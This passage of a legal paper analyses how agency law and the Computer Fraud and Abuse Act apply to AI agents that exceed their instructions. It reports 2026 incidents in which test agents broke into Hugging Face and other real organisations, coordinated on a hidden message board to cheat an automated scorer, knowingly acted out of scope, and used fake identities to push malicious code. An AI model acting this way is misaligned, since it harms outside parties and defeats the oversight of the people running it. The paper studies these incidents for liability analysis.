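A court can use section 2.02 as a guide to reading instructions without settling this debate. The question of what a user's words reasonably cover is much the same whether a person, a company or a program acts on them, even though a program can't be held liable for overstepping.

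### Cancelling a gym membership

A user tells an AI agent, "Cancel my gym membership and get back the $40 fee they charged me." She is signed in to her account on the gym's website. Her partner's plan is linked to the same account, and the site lets her manage both plans. The gym has not told the provider to stay away. The table shows how the user's limit and the gym's limit apply to four steps the AI agent might take.

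| Step | User's limit | Platform's limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening her billing page | Within: the AI agent needs it to find the fee | Within: her account opens the page | Neither has a complaint |
| Also cancelling her partner's linked plan | Beyond: she asked about her own membership | Within: her account can change both plans | Possibly a wrong against her or her partner, but probably not unauthorized access |
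| Using a staff login found on a page to issue the refund | Beyond, unless she approved the method | Beyond: the gym gave the login to its staff | Unauthorized access, even if the gym owes her the $40 |
| Copying other members' records | Beyond: the task doesn't need them | Beyond: her account doesn't cover them | Unauthorized access, and a complaint from the user as well |

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to cancel her gym membership and recover a fee. Looking at the billing page is incidental to that task, even though she never mentioned it, because the agent can hardly recover the fee otherwise. Filling in the refund form and answering the gym's questions about the charge are also incidental. Accepting a free month instead of the money is not incidental, because she asked to leave.

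The partner's plan is different because the user said "my" membership. Perhaps the site had pre-ticked a box marked "cancel all plans", and the AI agent left it ticked. A careful assistant would have noticed the box or asked. But the CFAA protects the gym's decision about who may enter its computers and what they may change there, and the gym lets this account cancel both plans. In *Van Buren*, even breaking the department's rule about using its database did not violate the CFAA, and the gym has no such rule. If every misreading of a user's wishes made access unauthorized, a federal offence could depend on an ambiguous phrase in a conversation the gym never saw.

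The answer is a little less certain if the browser runs on the provider's servers and the provider counts as accessing the gym's site. The provider has no account of its own, so it relies on the user's permission, and she did not want this step. But Kerr's test depends on whether the login served the account holder, and a clumsy attempt to do what she asked probably did. If the provider cancelled the partner's plan because a rival gym was paying it for new customers, it could no longer rely on her permission.

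If the gym charges a fee to restore the plan, the user may still have her own claim against the provider for breach of contract or carelessness. If the provider had agreed to be her legal agent, it would also have breached its duty to stay within its authority. The gym may be entitled to treat the cancellation as valid because it came through an account with the power to cancel the plan.

An AI agent can go beyond what a user asked without causing a loss the user could claim for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks only for suggestions about which emails to delete. The agent deletes some itself, and they turn out to be advertisements.

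An AI agent can also wrong the user by misusing information it was allowed to see. Section 8.05 of the Restatement forbids a legal agent to use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. A provider acting as the user's legal agent would breach that duty by selling her billing history to an advertiser, even though the AI agent had a good reason to open the billing page.

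Access to her account would be more clearly unauthorized if she withdrew her permission and the provider's cloud browser later used a saved login to get back in. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect once the legal agent has notice of it. After that, the provider would no longer have her permission, and the gym had never given it any.

The staff login gets the user the result she wanted, but she can't give the agent access she doesn't have. Finding the password on a carelessly published page makes the agent able to log in but doesn't authorize it to do so. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same distinction in their tests, where an AI agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them. This doesn't settle whether anyone has committed an offence, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the user may not have known about the login.

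An AI agent might open other members' records for a reason connected with her request, such as checking whether the gym had refunded them the same fee. That might strengthen her argument for a refund, but a reasonable assistant would not think she had agreed to the agent opening those records. As for the gym's permission, the records resemble Folder X in *Van Buren*, the part of the computer that is off limits. The provider's best defence would be that the gym had left the records open to anyone who visited the right address, so there was no gate. The user could still object that she never asked the agent to open them.

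### Steps the user has forbidden

An express ban overrides anything a legal agent could otherwise infer. If the user adds, "Leave my partner's plan alone," the AI agent can't treat cancelling that plan as incidental to its task, even if the site only lets users cancel both plans together. It should stop and tell the user. Cheong and colleagues note that agency law likewise requires legal agents who decline an instruction to inform the principal.

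If a gym member forbids her AI agent to open her billing page and it does so anyway, it hasn't broken the gym's limit, because her account may still open that page. Only she has a complaint. It is easier to prove than a complaint about an unstated limit, because nobody has to argue over what she meant. But the agent may not obey a ban written into a request. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which models missed more of a user's constraints as the constraints became more complex, which is one reason to put limits in a form that other software can enforce.

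New facts can also end authority that the user clearly gave. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a legal agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the AI agent discovers that cancelling this month triggers a $300 penalty, going ahead without asking would be hard to defend, because the user was trying to recover $40.

### "Do whatever it takes"

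Some instructions give almost no guidance about method. *Governing AI Agents* asks whether implicit limits apply when a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Under section 2.02 they do, because a reasonable reader considers the context of an instruction as well as its words.

If the gym user writes, "Do whatever it takes to get my $40 back," the AI agent may reasonably spend an hour with customer service or write to the manager. It might even dispute the charge with her bank, which would be doubtful under the original request. But most people use the phrase for emphasis, and few would expect anyone to break into a staff account or lie to get $40 back. If the gym waives the fee only for members who move away, falsely saying she is moving could get her accused of fraud, even though it involves no unauthorized access.

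She might show that she means the words literally by writing, for example, "Use someone else's login if you have to." Using the staff login would then be within what she allowed but still beyond what the gym allowed, and her instruction would be evidence against her. A legal agent doesn't have to follow unlawful instructions. According to Lumen Learning's law textbook, a principal is directly liable if they direct a legal agent to commit a tort or know that carrying out the instructions will harm someone.

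### Approval after the fact

A user may learn of a step she never authorized and approve of it. In agency law, a principal can ratify an act by approving it afterwards, and the law then treats the legal agent as having had authority all along. Stanford Law School applies this idea to AI agents. Even if a provider exceeded its authority, a court might consider whether the customer ratified the act.

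A user can normally ratify an AI agent's action only if she knows the important facts. If the agent reports that it has cancelled both plans and she replies, "Good, we both wanted to leave," she can hardly complain about the second cancellation. But if the report reads only, "Your membership is cancelled and the $40 is on its way," thanking the agent doesn't ratify a staff login she hasn't heard about. Silence is even weaker evidence of approval, because an agent may take dozens of steps in a few minutes and many users won't read the log.

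Her approval can't replace the gym's, whether she gives it before or after the AI agent uses a staff login. Approving it afterwards could make her position worse. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that a principal who ratifies a legal agent's tort becomes liable for it. A user who discovers how the AI agent obtained the refund would therefore be safer returning the $40 than keeping it.

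If the software is only her instrument and the provider is not her legal agent, then strictly speaking she has no one's act to ratify. Her later approval would still be useful evidence of what she wanted, and it would weaken any claim she made against the provider. Approval before the click is more useful to everyone, because if the AI agent shows her that the button will cancel two plans and she agrees, the second cancellation is part of her express instruction.

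## Recorded cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked people or organisations outside the test. Lawyers quickly began discussing the cases. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for an intrusion that no person had directed.

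These cases differ from Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, where Comet worked in accounts whose holders had asked for its help. Nobody with an account on the attacked systems had invited these agents in. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, the provider was also the user, because it had set the task.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a target program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

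*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

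Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

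The agents began with Hugging Face users' login credentials, which they found publicly exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into the company's production systems, ran their own commands there, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face clearly had not authorized this access. The data was behind logins and internal barriers, and finding the exposed passwords did not give the agents permission to use them, just as with the staff login in the gym example.

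The attack also went beyond what OpenAI had asked for. Some agents acknowledged this in the reasoning they wrote before acting. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but carried on, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and one that vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner, because the message would probably count as manipulating a person to get access. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined it. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

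The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around that check. By either account, they were trying to cheat, which the instructions prohibited.

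The message board makes it harder to say what each agent's instructions were. Agents gave one another assignments, and their training in teamwork may have led them to treat these as instructions. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. The assignments may explain how the attack spread, but they could not expand what the agents were permitted to do. In agency law, authority comes from the principal, and the agents giving out assignments had no more authority than the agents receiving them.

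Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read roughly 1,300 records, many of them enormous. They warn that the model, which had taken part in the attack, made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. Their counts of motives are therefore less reliable than the passages they quote.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report includes several warnings from before the breach:

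- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about.
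- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which connected the two events a day later. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

Some employees knew before the breach that agents had got past the limits of their tests. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knew Hugging Face would be a target. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. These dates matter for any claim that depends on what the company knew or should have known.

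The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI was the user, the provider and the owner of the computers. The agents broke the limits OpenAI had set in each role, but the intrusion raised no question of permission from anyone else.

### Anthropic's simulated targets

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The task was again to find a flag, this time on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. But the machines were connected to the internet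 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued. In two of the runs, it continued because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

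In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to go further. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it saw was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

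In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the company had no connection with the exercise.

These cases differ from the Hugging Face breach on authorization. The organisations had not agreed to anything, so the access was beyond the platform's limit from the start, but it was arguably within the user's limit at first. A human tester told that every reachable computer was part of a simulation could reasonably think that the job included attacking them. That understanding became less reasonable as contrary evidence built up, and in the four Opus 4.7 runs it is hard to defend after the model recognised a real company.

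Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This explanation fits the start of each run better than the end of the first case. It is also more comfortable for a company that sells the models, because it attributes the incidents to a mistake in the set-up.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew the connection was open during the runs, which began in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Meta and Google have since made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), and Meta also blamed a misconfigured test.

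### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, it deliberately uses permissive conditions, such as giving its agents open internet access and disabling some safety filters, to learn what the models could do in the wrong hands. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

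Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the AI Security Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that fake online identities were then used to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

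The institute had not told the models not to manipulate people. Cyber Daily quotes it as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The institute had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and it thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Still, a reasonable assistant would hardly read a request to solve a technical exercise as permission to deceive a stranger.

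It is less clear whether this was unauthorized access. Open-source projects commonly let outsiders propose changes, and someone who does so under a false name has lied to the maintainer but has not necessarily bypassed an access restriction. The case for unauthorized access would be much stronger if the maintainer had accepted the code and the code had given the agent access to other people's computers.

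In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. One possibility is that the model did not act on a limit that a person would have taken for granted. Stating limits may help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's instructions to the ExploitGym agents set a limit, and many of the agents knowingly exceeded it.

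### Research on Australian medical spending

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system while researching medical spending for the company. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

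OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The agent had not used an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agent did not reach individuals' medical records.

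This test case is the most useful for questions of authorization because an ordinary user could have given the same instruction. A request for research on medical spending plainly covers opening published statistics, and under *hiQ* nobody needs permission to view pages open to everyone. The internal files were on the same server but closed to the public, much like Folder X in *Van Buren*. A human researcher who couldn't find the figures would be expected to say so.

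OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The admission makes the facts easier to establish, but it doesn't determine what "authorization" means in a statute. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach.

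### Ordinary users' AI agents

All of these incidents happened in tests or training, mostly with some safeguards off, so they are limited evidence of how a customer's shopping agent would behave. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a public product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that a second model that checks risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own products, and even rare failures can affect many people if a product is popular.

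The tests also leave out the conflict at the centre of Amazon's case, between a customer's consent and a platform's refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the instructions, ran the agents and kept the records, so no customer was involved. In a consumer case, the user, the provider and the platform may all disagree about what the user allowed.

Consumer cases are less well documented. The shop had no reason to object in the case of the overpriced eggs mentioned earlier, but a gym booking in Australia raises harder questions. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, summarises a news report from August about a user who asked an AI assistant to book classes. The assistant modified the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the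 user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

The early booking may have been what the user wanted, but it broke the gym's rule. If the website had only failed to enforce that rule, the gym's complaint would be about how a customer used an open account. Modifying the system seems more serious, because the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access includes altering information without being entitled to.

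Removing the other customer from the waiting list went beyond the user's request and probably beyond the gym's permission too. In the earlier example, the gym let the user's account cancel the partner's linked plan as well as the user's own, but a gym would not normally let one customer remove a stranger from a waiting list. The person removed had no dealings with the assistant or its user, so the user's approval afterwards would not have helped. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other users or outside services may be involved.

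### How often AI agents overstep

Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, AI agents went beyond the user's instruction in almost one run in five. Anthropic was looking for entry into real organisations' systems, while Zhang and colleagues counted any step the instruction didn't cover, even one the user's account allowed. Neither figure shows how often agents do these things in ordinary use, because Anthropic reviewed hacking exercises and Zhang and colleagues wrote their tasks to test for overstepping.

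The evidence on reasoning effort also seems to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference, while OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. One possible explanation is that many of OpenAI's agents could not complete their tasks in the permitted way, which gave them more reason to look for a forbidden way than agents that could finish within the rules. Some also ran for days, and the extra time may have given them more opportunity to look.

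Several of the other cases also involved requests that may have been impossible as worded. The British institute's tasks had no apparent solution, the Australian health institute's data was not public, and the gym did not yet allow the booking. A few incidents can't establish a cause, and people are more likely to report cases that go wrong. But these cases suggest that users should be most careful when a request may be impossible as worded, such as a refund that the shop has already refused or a seat at a sold-out concert.

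## Judging by intent or by conduct

Nobody at OpenAI told its AI agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic knew that its test machines could reach the internet. Whether anyone is liable for the intrusions depends largely on the standard a court applies. Liability depends on what a person meant or knew under an intent-based standard, and on what happened or whether someone took reasonable care under a conduct-based one. The CFAA's rules on access are intent-based, but some of its rules on damage are nearly conduct-based.

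### What "intentionally" applies to

Section 1030(a)(2) punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), the leading case on intent under the CFAA, recounts why Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. A Senate report explained that the law should not punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The senators were concerned about people who had permission to use a computer and stumbled into somebody else's file.

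The word "intentionally" could apply only to the access, or also to the lack of authorization. Suppose a security tester has a contract to break into a client's server, mistypes the network address and breaks into a hospital's server instead. The tester meant to enter the computer at that address, but believed its owner had agreed. If "intentionally" applies only to the access, the tester is guilty.

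The Senate report supports the narrower reading of the offence, because it says prosecutions should focus on people with "a clear intent to enter, without proper authorization," other people's files. Kerr likewise wrote in the *New York University Law Review* that most unauthorized access statutes require knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorization. He added that there was little case law on the mental element because defendants had disputed it only in cases about damage.

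The distinction matters when AI agents take part in hacking tests. Anthropic intended its models to break into computers, and they did. Its best defence is that it believed those computers were part of the test, but this works only if the offence's mental element applies to the lack of authorization as well as to the access.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that a user who tells an AI agent to hack a system is using it as a tool, and is as guilty as someone who does so with ordinary software. According to the note, intent is hard to prove when the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, unless someone ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

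In the remaining situation, a broad instruction such as "Do whatever it takes" leads the AI agent to break into a system. Alston & Bird think a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and a user who should have foreseen an intrusion but didn't was careless and did not intend it.

Wilful blindness is a more promising argument. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that switched off its agents' logs because it suspected the agents were using stolen passwords might be treated as knowing that they were, but a shopper who never reads the log of a coffee filter order would not.

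### Three grades of damage

The damage offences in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* separate the mental state for the access from the mental state for its result. Subsection (a)(5) has three branches:

- (A) knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization,
- (B) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage,
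- (C) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and causing damage and loss.

For a first offence, the maximum sentence is normally ten years under branch (A), five under (B) and one under (C). The two longer maximums apply only if the offence caused a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Branch (C) requires no mental state for the damage, so someone who deliberately breaks into a computer is responsible for the damage they cause, even if they were careful once inside.

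Cohen and colleagues, the lawyers who raised the question of CFAA liability after the July incidents, suggest that a prosecutor could use branch (B) by arguing that it is reckless to run a highly capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. That argument is incomplete, because "recklessly" describes how the defendant caused the damage, and branch (B) still requires the defendant to have intended the access. The prosecutor would also have to prove damage, which the statute defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so copying a private file may not be enough.

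Branches (B) and (C) also don't mention exceeding authorized access. If an AI agent accidentally deletes records in an account its user is allowed to open, the user has probably not committed any of the three offences.

### The Morris worm

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm could get into a computer by guessing passwords, by using a feature that let trusted machines skip the password, or by exploiting flaws in two programs, one that handled email and one that gave out limited information about the computer's users.

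Morris did not want the worm to disrupt anything. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. But he realised that programmers could keep the worm out by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

Morris had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. He released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. Copies piled up, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

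A jury convicted Morris under the version of § 1030(a)(5) then in force. That version covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorized use, causing at least $1,000 in losses. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. A House committee had given this reading some support by calling the offence a "malicious damage" felony. The government relied on a comma that separated the access phrase from the damage phrase. The Second Circuit did not think the comma settled the matter and gave more weight to a change from the 1984 law. That law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version used "intentionally" only once, before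 the access. The court concluded that prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the access but not that he intended the damage. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could send mail to other machines on the network. The court disagreed because he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other computers, rather than using the program to send mail. The worm was also designed to reach machines where he had no account and to guess their passwords.

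### A provider that never chose the target

Morris did not choose the individual computers his worm entered and could not have listed them. This didn't help him, because he had designed the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use. *Morris* therefore undermines a provider's possible defence that nobody at the company picked the victim. A company that released an AI agent to break into whatever servers it could find would intend the access just as Morris did.

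Unlike Morris, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their AI agents to attack test machines, and they had tried, or thought they had arranged, to keep the agents away from everyone else's. *Morris* doesn't require proof that a defendant intended the damage, but it still requires proof of intentional access without authorization, which is the element missing here. The worm did spread "without further direction from its creator", as Cohen and colleagues stress, but Morris had already directed it to enter other people's computers.

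Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a federal trial court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. The case is limited as a precedent in the same way, because Porsche meant to send the update even though the damage was an accident.

The intent requirement may be easier to meet in a shopping dispute than after a serious break-in. If a court found that a provider such as Perplexity was the one accessing the shop, the provider could hardly call the access accidental, because it had built its product to use shopping sites.

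*Morris* could matter more for users with bad intentions. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to guess a former employer's password and look at one salary file, and the agent does so but then wipes the database. The user intended the unauthorized access, so not having wanted anything deleted would be no defence under branch (C).

### What federal prosecutors have to prove

The Justice Department's charging policy for computer fraud is in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Manual, its internal handbook, last updated in May 2022. Under this policy, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized.

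Knowing the facts is different from knowing the law. A provider that has read and understood a platform's cease-and-desist letter knows the relevant fact, even if its lawyers say the letter has no legal effect. The manual lists other possible evidence of knowledge, including the defendant's own statements or behaviour and a technical barrier, even one that failed.

An AI agent's written reasoning does not fit easily into that list. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was out of scope. If a human intruder had written this, it would be close to a confession. But the defendant would be OpenAI or one of its employees, and the agents' notes don't show what anyone there knew. That would change if an employee had read the notes during the attack and let it continue.

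The manual is narrower than the statute in some respects. Prosecutors may bring an "exceeds authorized access" case only if code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas and the defendant has entered an area closed to them. They may not charge someone merely for breaking the terms of a website open to the public, so a shopper who ignores a ban on AI agents should be safe from prosecution. But the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs such as Amazon.

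It also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. AI companies might invoke this after a hacking test goes wrong, but the definition of such research fits them poorly. It covers people who access a computer solely to find or fix its flaws, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make computers of that kind safer. OpenAI was measuring its own models rather than testing Hugging Face's security.

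Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing § 1030 and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), this includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" later used for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order does not change the elements of the offence. Its wording, "utilizes AI to illegally access" and "employing AI agents", fits people who deliberately hack with AI better than it fits companies whose tests go wrong. The first of those companies' disclosures came several weeks after the order was signed.

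Officials have since been cautious about those companies. ABC News reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every AI company that has disclosed an intrusion. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

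### Bailey, Kajunju and Ohm on the AI companies

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed lawyers who disagree about whether the CFAA can apply to these companies. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped write its policy on security research, doubts that it can. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he said. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral.

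The main objection to Bailey's account is that a company may know much more about the risk than it suggests. OpenAI's staff had learned before the Hugging Face breach that agents were getting past the limits of their tests. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also points out that courts can combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company. This might help prove that OpenAI was aware of a danger, but it would not easily prove that OpenAI intended an intrusion that no employee wanted. Bailey's reading of the present statute therefore seems right. His doubt about amending it is less convincing, because Congress could make it an offence to recklessly release software that breaks into other people's computers. That rule would apply to both worms and AI agents.

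Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI governance, thinks that after the first incident in which AI agents hacked someone, the provider could say it hadn't known they might. "Once we've had a second or third or fourth, we can't say that anymore," he told Johnson.

This is a strong argument about risk, but its use of "knowing" is too broad. A car maker knows that some of its cars will be in fatal accidents, but it doesn't knowingly kill anyone. Similarly, a provider that knows its AI agents sometimes break out of tests knows there is a danger, and ignoring a serious danger is recklessness. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion from their experiments, in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal through a series of failures and sometimes used deception when negotiating. They argue that such evidence makes it harder for companies to deny knowing of the risk, which supports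 a finding of recklessness when a company deploys these agents without adequate safeguards. However, a finding of recklessness would not satisfy § 1030(a)(2).

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said at a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

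Substituting employees for the agents shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing intent, since an employee has a mind and the law can attribute the employee's intent to the company. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* objects to such comparisons on the ground that AI agents are "fundamentally software". Even with real employees, an American company is generally criminally liable for an employee's crime only if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly to benefit the company. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on its own test were doing neither.

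Ohm's test is more persuasive as an argument about what the law should be. The intrusion Hugging Face suffered was the same whether an employee or a program carried it out, and it seems wrong that a company could reduce its responsibility by automating the work.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if liability depends on intent, using an AI program instead of a person might give immunity, because AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They argue that the law should hold the people and organisations that design, maintain and use AI programs to objective standards. These people and organisations would have to take reasonable care even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Any higher standard the law already sets,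 such as the one for trustees, would still apply.

They find two precedents for this in existing law. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention, for example by treating people as having intended the near-certain results of their acts. In other cases, such as negligence, courts ignore what the defendant was thinking and compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that the messages were threatening, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of crossing an uncertain line. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin think this reason doesn't apply to it.

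But the people behind the software would be the ones on trial. A company's engineers can go to prison and a user can be frightened out of using an AI agent, so the concern about liberty still applies. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. They do not discuss hacking, where the same reasoning could make carelessness a crime. Courts couldn't adopt the proposal under § 1030(a)(2) anyway, because in 1986 Congress rejected liability for careless access.

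*Governing AI Agents* raises a different problem, that negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm and so may not suit software whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers this well by pointing out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. After the published incidents, a company can foresee that an AI agent may break into a system, even if it can't predict which system.

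### One intrusion under five standards

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability requires none of them.

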